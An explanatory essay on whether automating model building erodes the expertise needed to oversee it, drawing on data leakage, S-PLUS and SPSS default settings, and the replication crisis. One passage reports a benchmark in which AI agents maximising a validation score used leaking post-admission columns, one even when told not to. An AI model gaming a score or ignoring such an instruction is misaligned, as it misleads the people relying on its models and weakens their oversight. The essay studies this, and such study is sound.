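# Whether automating model development erodes the expertise needed to oversee it

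## What is automated in building a model, and what overseeing it requires

A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past records to compute an estimate, such as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Model development consists of framing the prediction task, preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and releasing it for use. Software has taken over more and more of this work in three waves. Statistical packages, which spread from the 1960s, let analysts fit a standard model with a command instead of programming the arithmetic. Automated machine learning (AutoML), which spread in the 2010s, also searches for a good type of model and good settings for a given dataset. The third wave is AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out many steps. They can write the code, clean the data, run the experiments and report the result.

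Each wave of automation has let people with less skill build a model that runs. It is harder to tell whether it has also left people less able to notice when a model is wrong, because many important errors are hard to recognize as errors.

### A readmission model, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day a patient goes home, how likely that patient is to return within 30 days, so that nurses can phone those most at risk. The framing consists of an outcome, a group of patients and a moment of prediction. An analyst then prepares a table of 10,000 past stays, with columns for age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier admissions. At the US rate of 13.9 readmissions per 100 stays, reported by the federal health research agency AHRQ, 1,390 of those rows belong to patients who came back. The table also has a "return code" column, which clerks fill in when a patient comes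 back, to link the new stay to the old one. They do this for 95% of returns, and the column is blank for all other stays.

The analyst loads the table into a modelling tool, which uses every column as a predictor unless the analyst changes that setting. The tool holds back a random fifth of the rows, trains several candidate models on the rest, and keeps the one that performs best on the held-back rows. This measure of performance is called the validation score. A common score for this kind of task is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who came back above a random patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

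The code runs without a warning, and the score is excellent. The return-code column alone would give an AUROC of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, because it separates 95% of the returning patients from the patients who did not return, and the other 5% tie with the patients who did not return.

The hospital then starts using the model. On the day of discharge nobody has come back yet, so the return code is blank for every patient. In the original table, the patients with a blank code included 8,610 who stayed away and about 70 who returned, a rate of 0.8%. The model therefore gives the typical patient a risk of around 1%, when the true figure is about 14%, and the nurses' call list stays empty. It probably also ranks patients poorly, because it had only those 70 or so returns left from which to learn how age or diagnosis affects risk.

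This is a silent failure, an error that stops nothing and yields a plausible result. Its cause is data leakage: the training or test data contained information that would not be available when the hospital uses the model, which inflated the measured performance. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) described leakage as one of the field's best-known mistakes. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorted it into eight types under three headings: the training and test data mix, the model uses predictors that it should not have access to, or the test data differ from the population that the claim is about. The return code falls under the second heading. The project's Princeton University website, which has the same title, keeps a running list that had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

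Testing on held-back data does not protect against this, because the held-back rows come from the same table and include the same column. Testing on a later year's data doesn't either. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a published model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. The model scored 0.870 on unseen records from the following year, but five of its six most important predictors were drugs for high blood pressure.

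### What it takes to notice

Someone who knew the literature on readmission would immediately distrust a score of 0.975. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Sharda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine US studies, in which most models scored between about 0.60 and 0.77. A much larger recent model, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026), reached 0.799 on 30-day readmission, against 0.719 for a conventional baseline. Readmission depends on things that happen after the patient leaves, so a near-perfect forecast is a sign that something is wrong.

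But a sense of what is plausible catches only crude leaks. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examines models that use a US health survey to identify people who have had a heart attack. Dozens of studies report scores near 0.89. The team trained ten kinds of model on 442,067 respondents, then removed two columns that tend to follow a heart diagnosis, one for a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and one for a chest scan. All ten models' scores fell by about 0.05. Someone who checked a new model against the published scores would have found 0.89 reassuring, because the published models had the same fault.

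Settling the matter requires knowing how and when each value entered the table. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real parallel to the return code. Hospitals use diagnosis codes for billing and finalise them only after discharge. The team trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from those codes alone and got AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976; "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care" were among the strongest predictors. They then reviewed 100 well-cited modelling studies that used the same family of hospital databases. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that same stay, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

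The obvious fix, using only the diagnoses that some records flag as present on admission, can also fail, because coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to set the moment of prediction in advance, then check with clinicians and data staff whether the hospital knew each variable's value by then.

A model's score can be inflated even when no single column in the data is the cause. The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals, recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays. It scored 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.47, no better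 than chance, when they counted only predictions made before staff ordered any test or treatment that suggested they already suspected sepsis. Some of that last drop may be because records contain less information early in a stay. But to think of making this comparison, a person has to know that doctors often act on sepsis before it meets the formal definition.

The moment of prediction is part of how the problem is framed and isn't recorded in the table, so nothing stops a tool given only a table and a score to maximise from using information recorded after that moment. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents synthetic hospital records, including some columns that staff would fill in only after admission, and asked for the best possible AUROC in predicting death. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra used such a column in 10 of 10 runs when the instructions left out the time of prediction,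 and in none of 10 when they specified admission. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the columns either way, while the older GPT-4o used them in 4 of 10 runs even when told not to. A simple search procedure with no language model, which kept adding whichever column most improved the validation score, also used the post-admission columns every time. The incentive to use them comes from the score. One sentence of instruction was enough to stop GPT-6-astra from using them, but someone had to know that the instruction was needed.

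### Oversight and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that an actor has oversight of a development process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing its outputs for errors. The paper is about AI companies, but its definitions also fit the hospital. Oversight requires both understanding and control, so a manager who signs off every model without understanding any falls short, as does an analyst who understands the return code but has no say over the release.

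The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. For example, the hospital may employ someone who would spot the return code in a minute but never ask her to look.

Because the gap is defined as a difference, automation can narrow or widen it. Automation could narrow it by freeing time for review, leaving fuller logs than human work does, supplying better monitoring tools, or making fewer mistakes. It could widen it if people lose the hands-on familiarity that lets them spot errors, or if there is more to check and more at stake in each decision. Chan and colleagues present these as possibilities and propose ways to measure them, but do not report whether the gap has narrowed or widened.

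### Does checking depend on building?

If people lose the skill of building models, the effect on oversight depends on how much checking a model requires that skill. The evidence from known cases is mixed.

Finding the blood-pressure error did not require building a model. The critics read a list of predictors in an appendix and recognised lisinopril and losartan as blood-pressure drugs. They also argued that a checker needs some idea of how each predictor relates to the outcome over time, and that no statistical method can identify leakage. The second claim is slightly too strong, because a ranking of predictors by importance showed where to look for this leak, though recognising it took knowledge of pharmacology.

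Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete shared code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat an older statistical method. Readers could not have caught any of these errors from the papers alone. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which a list of predictors doesn't show. Finding that error requires reading the code and knowing the correct order of the steps, and people mostly learn that order by building models.

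Being able to build a model does not guarantee the check either. The 37 studies that used diagnosis codes came from people who could build and publish a model. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of the same researchers' earlier model of deaths in intensive care. The audit found that the model had included each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until discharge. The researchers had missed this when they built the model, but they were well placed to find it later because the figure was inside one component of a structure they had designed.

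How much a checker needs experience building models seems to depend on the type of error. A hospital that lost its model builders could still protect itself against errors that lie in what a column means by having a clinician review the list of columns. But automating model building removes the experience from which checkers learn to spot errors in how the code handles the data. All these examples are errors that somebody eventually caught, so they cannot show how many a checker without building experience would miss.

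### Five routes from automation to weaker oversight

Automation could weaken oversight by five routes, and each predicts something different.

**Hidden steps.** The tool carries out some steps without showing them to the user, such as including the return code by default. If this makes errors harder to catch, equally trained people should catch fewer of them when a tool hides a step than when it shows it. Evidence against this would be that hiding the step made no difference, or that the logs kept by automated tools helped reviewers find more errors than they find in work done by hand.

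An easier tool can lower the average skill of its users by letting in people who could not have built a model before. If 100 analysts who each catch 60% of leaks are joined by 100 newcomers who each catch 20%, the average falls from 60% to 40%, though no one has lost any skill. A falling average is therefore weak evidence that tools erode anyone's ability. A higher rate of undetected errors among newcomers than among experienced users of the same tool would support this explanation. Equal rates would count against it, as would evidence that trained people review the newcomers' models before release.

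**Lost practice** is deskilling in the strict sense, where a person loses a skill they once had through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry about industrial automation in 1983. Testing it means following individuals over time and measuring their unaided detection, the share of errors they find when the usual automated check is unavailable. A decline among those who handed over the work, but not among colleagues who kept doing it, would support this explanation. Stable detection after years of automated work would count against it.

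A beginner whose tool does the work may never acquire the skill. Comparing experienced staff before and after the tool was introduced would miss this, since they learned without it. A better test would compare beginners who learned with the tool to similar beginners who learned without it, with both groups later looking for errors unaided. If the tool-taught group did as well or better, that would be evidence against the idea that the tool keeps beginners from learning the skill.

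**Automation can produce more output than people can review.** Oversight can weaken by this route even if no one loses any skill. An analyst who carefully checks one readmission model a month cannot check forty as carefully. Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generated half of the company's new code by early 2026. Two of the measures they propose would help test this route: how researchers divide their time, and what share of AI-generated work turns out to have defects at each level of human review. The route would be supported if reviewers as able as before spent less time on each item and missed more defects. Evidence that the hours saved by automation went into review would count against it, as would evidence that automated work contained so few errors that lighter review let no more of them through. Chan and colleagues note that the saved hours could instead go into advancing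 AI capabilities, which could add to the oversight needed.

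## How easier statistical packages hid errors and brought in new users

Researchers have used statistical packages for more than fifty years, and the mistakes users make have been recorded over that time. The record mostly concerns steps the software hides, less trained users and the volume of output. It contains little evidence about whether users lost skill, because almost none of it follows the same people over time.

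### From Fortran to menus

In the mid-1960s, a social scientist who wanted to run a regression on a computer usually had to write the program. *SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, by Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne, traces how this changed in British sociology. Researchers learned the programming language Fortran, with help from textbooks such as *Fortran Programming for the Behavioral Sciences* (1967). In 1968, Norman Nie, Tex Hull and Dale Bent at Stanford University wrote the Statistical Package for the Social Sciences (SPSS), which produced tables, summary statistics and regressions on command. SAS, Minitab and dozens of other packages came into use alongside it.

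Early SPSS was hard to use. British users in the 1970s still needed considerable programming skill, and they entered both data and instructions on punched cards, where one mistake meant throwing the card away. Sara Arber, who began teaching at the University of Surrey in 1974, recalled that students punched their cards, sent the job to a computer in London overnight, and got back either results or an error message. One user had several runs fail before he realized he had typed exclamation marks instead of the number one.

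Those mistakes were obvious because they stopped the run. A mistyped age or a badly chosen model would have gone through without a warning. But working with punched cards demanded a reasonable grasp of statistics, as Uprichard and colleagues point out, and it kept out anyone who wasn't prepared to put up with it.

SPSS reached personal computers in the mid-1980s, still with typed commands, and moved to Windows menus after 1992. In *New Software For PCs Helps Take Anxiety Out Of Statistics*, Andrews wrote in The Scientist that developers had "tried hard to reach the nonstatistician". She thought the new programs could help a scientist who understood the basics, but cautioned that they might not replace that understanding.

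Teaching also moved from classroom discussion to the computer lab, where students learned which menus to open and which parts of the output to read. Textbooks gave less space to how researchers construct and interpret their data. The layout of the menus probably influenced which methods people used. For example, SPSS put the histogram on its main graph menu and the stem-and-leaf plot behind an options box, although the stem-and-leaf plot is more informative because it shows the numbers themselves as well as the shape of their distribution.

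This history rests on documents, the company's own account and colleagues' memories. These sources are good evidence that teaching changed, but they cannot show that a student in 2000 would have missed errors that a student in 1975 would have caught. The two groups also differed, since the 1975 students were fewer and had been willing to work with punch cards.

### A stopping rule in S-PLUS

The best-documented case of a hidden step doing damage involves experts. In the 1990s epidemiologists began to relate the number of deaths in a city each day to that day's air pollution, measured as PM10, the weight of particles under 10 micrometres across in a cubic metre of air. Their model had this general form:

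log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(calendar time) + day-of-week effect

Here s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves whose shape the software estimates from the data. They account for weather, seasons and slow trends, which affect deaths far more than pollution does. The researchers wanted to estimate β, which gives the percentage rise in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of PM10. Most groups fitted this generalized additive model (GAM) with the *gam* function in the commercial package S-PLUS.

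An ordinary linear regression has an exact solution, but for a GAM with two or more smooth curves, the software has to approach the solution step by step, using a procedure called backfitting. It starts with every term at zero. To estimate the pollution term, it subtracts its current estimates of all the other terms from the outcome and fits the pollution term to what is left. It does the same for temperature, then for time. It repeats the cycle until one full pass changes the average squared error by less than a set tolerance, or until it reaches a maximum number of cycles. An outer loop, which adapts the method to counts of deaths, has its own tolerance and maximum. In S-PLUS 3.4, both loops defaulted to a tolerance of 0.001 and a maximum of 10 iterations.

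A simplified case shows how stopping early distorts the estimate. A single seasonal variable replaces the smooth curves, and pollution and season are both standardized. In this example, the true effect on deaths is 0.02 for pollution and 0.30 for season, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.6. In the first cycle, the software fits pollution before it has estimated the effect of season, so it attributes some of the seasonal deaths to pollution. The estimated pollution effect is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.20, ten times the true value. Each later cycle moves some of the excess to season, and after k cycles the estimate is 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.6^(2k−1).

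| Cycle | Estimated pollution effect | Fall in average squared error since the last cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | – |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.0180 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| True value | 0.020 | |

The fourth cycle improves the fit by less than 0.001, so the software stops and reports 0.028, which is 42% too high. The stopping rule is based on the fit, which depends on the square of the remaining error in the estimate and so barely changes while the estimate is still well off. The excess is the same size whatever the true pollution effect, so it is a larger percentage of small effects.

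Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 series of daily deaths from Pittsburgh's records for 1987 to 1994. The true effect was set at 0.51% more deaths per 10 micrograms, and the default settings overestimated it by 36% on average. Setting the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁵ and the maximum number of cycles to 1,000 reduced the bias to 7%. An alternative model, with curves that ordinary regression methods can fit, reduced it to 2%. The bias was larger when pollution tracked weather and season more closely, and larger in percentage terms when the true effect was smaller.

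The team then rechecked its published results for the 90 largest US cities. The estimated rise in deaths per 10 micrograms of PM10 fell from 0.41% to 0.27% with the strict settings and to 0.21% with the alternative model. The standard errors were only 0.05 or 0.06, so there was still evidence that pollution raises deaths. But the published effect was one and a half to two times the corrected estimates, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using estimates like it to calculate the burden of disease. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, recount that the discovery delayed the agency's review of its particle limits. Officials identified nearly 40 published papers that relied on GAMs and asked the researchers to reanalyse their data.

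Two groups have a claim to discovering the convergence problem. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, say that the Johns Hopkins University team came across it while exploring how sensitive its results were to modelling choices. Reid (2005), in a set of lecture slides titled *Statistics in the News*, says that Tim Ramsay and Rick Burnett at Health Canada found it first. Ramsay and Burnett's work also exposed a separate fault in *gam*, which calculated standard errors using a shortcut that treated the smooth curves as straight lines and so made the estimates look more certain than they were. The Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003) credits both institutions.

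The people who caught these errors knew how backfitting works and that the effect they were after was tiny compared with the seasonal swings around it. They could also fit the same data in a different way and compare the answers. Finding the first clue took much less expertise, because anyone who tightened the tolerance and ran the model again would have seen the estimate fall. Dominici and colleagues recommend this as a routine check, but users can do it only if they know there is a tolerance to change.

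Poor training does not explain the long delay. A news report that Reid quotes said the setting went unchecked for years "despite significant statistical expertise in all the groups". In *Computers don't make mistakes, people do*, a message to users of the rival package Stata, Pagano (2002) put the delay at five years and blamed researchers who had accepted a default "without investigating its effects". According to Dominici and colleagues, using the defaults had been standard practice in environmental epidemiology.

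A researcher who programs the backfitting loop by hand has to type in a tolerance, so the choice is at least visible. That researcher might still have typed 0.001, particularly on a slow computer. The S-PLUS case fits the idea that hiding a step makes errors harder to catch, but there was no comparison group of researchers who saw the step. The case does reveal a problem peculiar to shared software, because studies using the same default tend to err in the same direction. Researchers in different cities could find similar effects and take the agreement as confirmation, when part of it came from that default.

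### A default that outlived the objections

The makers of S-PLUS tightened the default soon after the problem became known, but in factor analysis a questionable set of defaults has lasted for decades.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits behind many measurements, for instance whether the answers to 20 questionnaire items reflect two traits or three. The analyst has to make three main choices, and a factor-analysis command in SPSS with nothing else specified makes all of them:

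- **The model.** SPSS uses principal components, a method that compresses all the variation in the data into summary scores, including the variation due to measurement error. Factor analysis proper separates what the items have in common from what is specific to each.
- **The number of factors.** SPSS keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one. An eigenvalue is the amount of variation a component accounts for, in units of one measured item, so the rule keeps any component that accounts for more than a single item does.
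- **The rotation**, which re-expresses the factors so that they are easier to interpret. The default is varimax, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated with each other. (The menu version of SPSS preselects the first two choices but leaves rotation to the user.)

*Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* (Preacher and MacCallum, 2003) shows what can go wrong with this combination, which its users nicknamed "Little Jiffy". It uses J. S. Armstrong's 1967 example of a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways, such as volume, weight and surface area. All 11 measurements derive from five basic quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift's analysis finds three components, which account for 90.7% of the variation, and he names them compactness, intensity and shortness. Density and cost per pound fall on the same component,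 although they seem unrelated.

The failure appears to have been silent, with a tidy result, a high percentage and no warning. The eigenvalue rule comes from a 1954 proof that the number of eigenvalues above one is a minimum for the number of factors, provided that the model holds exactly in the whole population. Researchers apply it to samples, where the model never holds exactly, and treat the minimum as the actual number of factors. Varimax did not suit the boxes either, because it keeps factors uncorrelated. Armstrong had required each box to be at least as long as it was wide and at least as wide as it was thick. When Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 boxes by his method, the correlations between the three dimensions ranged from 0.22 to 0.60.

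Armstrong blamed factor analysis itself, whereas Preacher and MacCallum blame the way he used it. They find six faults, only three of which are the Little Jiffy choices. Some of the others are in the data, such as measurements like volume that are not linear functions of the underlying quantities. They concede that Little Jiffy sometimes works well, for example when the items contain little error and the factors are uncorrelated. But a researcher cannot know in advance whether these conditions hold.

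Statisticians were already objecting to the use of components in place of factors in the 1930s. Preacher and MacCallum cite further warnings from 1979, 1986, 1993, 1995 and 1999, and list 16 articles published in respected journals between 1994 and 2000 that still followed Little Jiffy in whole or in part. These are examples and don't show how common the practice was. In 2023, the methods blog post *SPSS defaults that can lead you astray when performing exploratory factor analysis* was still warning students and researchers about the same software.

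Armstrong's example appeared a year before SPSS existed, so the package did not create the habit, but it did make it easy to keep. The contrast with S-PLUS probably comes from the type of fault. The old *gam* settings produced wrong results for the analysis the user had requested, which a programmer could fix. Little Jiffy has no bug to repair, because it correctly performs an analysis that the user may not have intended.

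Even a careful user who overrides the defaults may not get the method they expect. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, found that two factor-analysis procedures in SPSS work differently from the procedures of the same name in a package for the free statistical language R. Someone who reads "promax rotation" in a paper therefore doesn't know exactly what the software did.

### Do users check the assumptions?

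Most statistical methods give trustworthy results only under certain conditions. A standard linear regression, for example, assumes that the relationships are roughly straight lines and that the scatter around them is about equally wide throughout. *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses Across the General Linear Model* notes that statistical software output usually does not fully show whether such conditions hold, so the user has to check them.

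Published papers rarely report checking the assumptions behind their statistical methods. *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing* cites one estimate that fewer than 25% of studies in fields such as psychology, linguistics and education report any checks, and another that 2% of psychology studies using linear regression reported them both openly and correctly. In medicine, *Statistical Assumptions in Orthopaedic Literature* reviewed 201 studies that used regression and found none that reported checking every assumption. Of the 106 that used logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, 13 reported meeting at least one assumption.

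Researchers may check a technique's assumptions without reporting that they did. To test this, Hoekstra, Kiers and Johnson (2012), in *Are Assumptions of Well-Known Statistical Techniques Checked, and Why (Not)?*, gave 30 researchers invented data and asked them to analyse it as they would their own, in their usual workplace. The tasks called for common techniques such as t-tests and regression. The researchers rarely checked the assumptions, and interviews afterwards showed that many did not know what the assumptions were or how much violating them mattered.

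The missing reports do seem to reflect missing checks, though 30 people is a small sample. It is harder to blame the software, because the study had no group who wrote their own code and nobody ran the same test in 1970. Skipping a check is also sometimes harmless, because several of these methods tolerate moderate violations of their assumptions. The interviews are the most telling part because they showed that most of the researchers who skipped a check had not first judged the method to be robust.

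Some developers have responded by making the tools even easier to use. *Smart data analysis V2* notes that many non-statisticians neither know the assumptions of statistical methods nor think to check them, and offers these users a user-friendly program.

### New users and more papers

Mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, is one demanding method that became easy to run. *PROCESS* (Hayes, 2012) describes a free add-on for SPSS and SAS that combines the functions of several earlier tools for this analysis, and also gives a primer on the concepts. The add-on became very popular in psychology, where a user can now choose a ready-made model and get a result in a few clicks.

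The result of a mediation analysis depends on assumptions that no software output can confirm. Suppose a school randomly assigns pupils to mentoring, measures their confidence afterwards and later records their exam marks. The analysis estimates how mentoring affects confidence, then how confidence relates to marks among pupils with the same mentoring status, and multiplies the two estimates.

Now suppose that mentoring raises confidence by one point, but neither mentoring nor confidence affects marks. Instead, ability raises both confidence and marks, with each standard deviation of ability adding one point to confidence and two to the exam mark. Other influences cause as much variation in confidence as ability does. In the analysis, an extra point of confidence will then go with an extra mark, so the estimated effect of mentoring on marks through confidence will be 1 × 1 = 1, when the true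 effect is zero. Randomly assigning pupils to mentoring does not prevent this error, because the school did not randomise confidence. Comparing how well different models fit does not reveal it either, since with three variables a model that reverses the order of cause and effect can fit the data equally well.

A hand-written program would have given the same wrong answer, but PROCESS let researchers get it with less knowledge, and without the specialist or course they once needed. This may plausibly have multiplied errors. Showing that it did would require comparing mediation studies from before and after PROCESS, or users with and without training.

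The data scientist Sean Taylor argues in his blog post *The Statistics Software Signal* that software that takes little training to operate tends to attract people with little training. He says he trusts results from R more because R is hard to learn.

An influx of less trained users can let more errors through. For example, suppose a field has 100 experienced analysts who each run five analyses a year. One analysis in five initially contains a serious error, and the analysts catch and fix 60% of these. An easy package then brings in 300 newcomers, who also run five analyses each but catch only 20% of their errors.

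| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 100 | 400 |
| Average share of errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Analyses per year | 500 | 2,000 |
| Analyses with an undetected error | 40 (8%) | 280 (14%) |
| Analyses without one | 460 | 1,720 |

Average competence has halved without anyone losing skill. Even if the package had made the experienced analysts better, so that they caught 70% of errors, the average would still have fallen, to 32.5%. Whatever the cause of the fall, readers are worse off because a paper picked at random is more likely to be wrong. But the remedy depends on the cause. Experienced people who have lost skill need practice, whereas newcomers need training or someone to review their work. The field also has nearly four times as many sound analyses as before, which may well be worth the extra errors if readers can tell which analyses are sound.

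### The NHANES papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 US residents in each two-year cycle. Its data are free, and so are several code libraries that download the data and run standard analyses. For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues searched the previous ten years for papers that used the survey to link a single predictor to a single health condition. They found 341, in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

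Twenty-eight of these papers reported a statistically significant link with depression, for predictors ranging from blood cadmium to dietary vitamin C. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If researchers test enough predictors, some will pass by luck, and none of the papers had corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues corrected the 28 results together using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false findings, and only 13 remained significant.

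That figure depends on the correction method. The more common and less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have removed none of the 28, because the weakest result had a p-value of 0.044. But both calculations include only the published tests. If the 28 were the successes from 100 tests and the 72 failures went unpublished, Benjamini–Hochberg would leave the same 13. Nobody knows the real number of tests, so "about half" is a reasonable guess at how many findings are shaky.

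Many of the papers also used only part of the data without giving a reason. Suchak and colleagues checked 14 that studied the same marker of inflammation, and only four had used every available survey year. Two of the 14 related the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. Trying different ranges of years until one gives a significant result takes minutes with the right library. Readers can't tell from the published papers which researchers did this and which had an innocent reason.

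In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that tested the same predictor against the same condition as at least one other. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. One of their examples suggests the harm that a lack of subject knowledge can do. Three papers reported that low vitamin D was associated with depression, but a more thorough analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The three papers had 30 citations in total, and the more thorough one had two.

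Easy statistical packages cannot explain the timing on their own, because they had been around for decades before 2022. Both teams suspect that language models, which can write the text as well as the code, made the difference. They also suspect paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications. The primary author had an affiliation in China on 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 and on 292 of the 316 after that, and Suchak and colleagues think incentives there may be part of the explanation. The people running a paper mill may know that its statistics are poor, in which case training them would not solve the problem.

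The NHANES papers are therefore weak evidence that untrained users make more mistakes, but better evidence about the volume of papers. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) notes that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed the processes at some journals.

### What packages improved

These problems don't justify going back to Fortran. A package does not make arithmetic slips the way a person with a calculator does, and because thousands of users run the same regression code, a gross fault in it is likely to be found. Packages did not eliminate copying errors, however, since people still had to transfer numbers from the output to the paper.

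A reduction in errors can outweigh a fall in average competence. In the calculation above, suppose the package also halves the share of analyses that start out with a serious error, from 20% to 10%. The 400 analysts would then let 140 errors through in 2,000 analyses, or 7%, slightly below the 8% when only experienced people did the work.

Packages also spread better methods. When Armstrong wrote in 1967, there was no fully satisfactory way to compute a rotation that lets factors correlate, so analysts who wanted one had to work it out by hand on graphs. By 2003, according to Preacher and MacCallum, several computed methods were ready to use. Similarly, before *gam*, few epidemiologists could have fitted a GAM, which lets the data determine the shape of a seasonal curve. The alternative was to assume a shape, which was hard to verify. Dominici and colleagues found 128 medical and biological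 papers from the previous eight years that mentioned GAMs, and despite the problems they had discovered, they still recommended the method with tighter settings.

Shared code also lets one expert's correction reach every user. Version 6.1 of S-PLUS cut the default tolerance from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷ and raised the maximum number of cycles from 10 to 30, so users who upgraded got a better answer without having to know why. The Hopkins team and Trevor Hastie, one of the inventors of GAMs, then released an extended version of *gam* that calculates the standard errors correctly. If 40 research groups had each written their own program, someone would have had to find the faults in each one.

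The correction did not change results already in print, so the EPA had to ask for new analyses one paper at a time. It also depended on a few people who understood the software's internals and happened to examine them. A software update could fix a setting built into the software, such as a tolerance, but not a researcher's choice of which survey years to include or which predictors to leave out.

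## What the replication crisis shows about skill and undetected errors

In the early 2010s, many psychologists began to doubt that published findings in their field would hold up if someone repeated the studies. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals and reported the results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. Researchers in other fields have since found similar problems, and people now call this the replication crisis.

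These failures mean that a lot of weak results got past their authors, reviewers and readers. One reason could be that people with too little training were using easy software. Another is that journals and employers reward striking results, which gives even skilled researchers little reason to look for flaws in them.

### How half of published findings can fail without a mistake

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, has since run larger tests across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new samples were typically large enough that an effect of the original size would almost certainly be detected. About half of the papers (49%) replicated. The median correlation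 fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and 1% in the repeats.

The replication rate depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Replication problems also occur outside social science. *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* reports that 56% of 25 repeated studies agreed with the original on whether the result was significant.

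About half of published findings can fail to replicate even when the researchers are competent. Suppose that careful researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their samples are small, so they detect only half of the true effects, which gives 50 positive results. The usual significance threshold lets through 5% of the 900 false ideas, which gives another 45. Journals publish only these 95 positive results. A large repeat of each study would confirm nearly all of the 50 real effects and about one of the others, so around 54% of the published findings would replicate, even though a colleague would find no mistakes in the original data or code.

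A low replication rate is therefore weak evidence of low skill. Rerunning the original analysis on the original data tests for mistakes more directly, because it should give the same numbers every time. The Center for Open Science, which led SCORE, says that about half of the claims it checked this way reproduced precisely and roughly three-quarters at least approximately. Some mismatches reflect missing information rather than errors. According to The New York Times (2026), the team got exactly the same results less than half the time when it had to write its own code. Reproducibility tended to be higher in more recent papers, which one would not expect if easier software had been steadily lowering standards. But it was also higher in journals that required authors to share data, and such rules have become more common.

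### Misreading the p-value

In the example of the 1,000 ideas, 45 of the 95 published findings (47%) are false, although every one has a p-value below 0.05. Many people would expect about 5% to be false. But a p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. The chance that a published finding is false also depends on how many of the ideas were true to begin with.

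Haller and Krauss, in *Misinterpretations of Significance* (2002), tested how well 113 students and staff in psychology departments at six German universities understood statistical significance. They showed participants an experimental result with a p-value of 0.01 and six false statements about what it meant. All 44 students accepted at least one of the statements, as did about 90% of the 39 researchers who did not teach methods and 80% of the 30 people who did.

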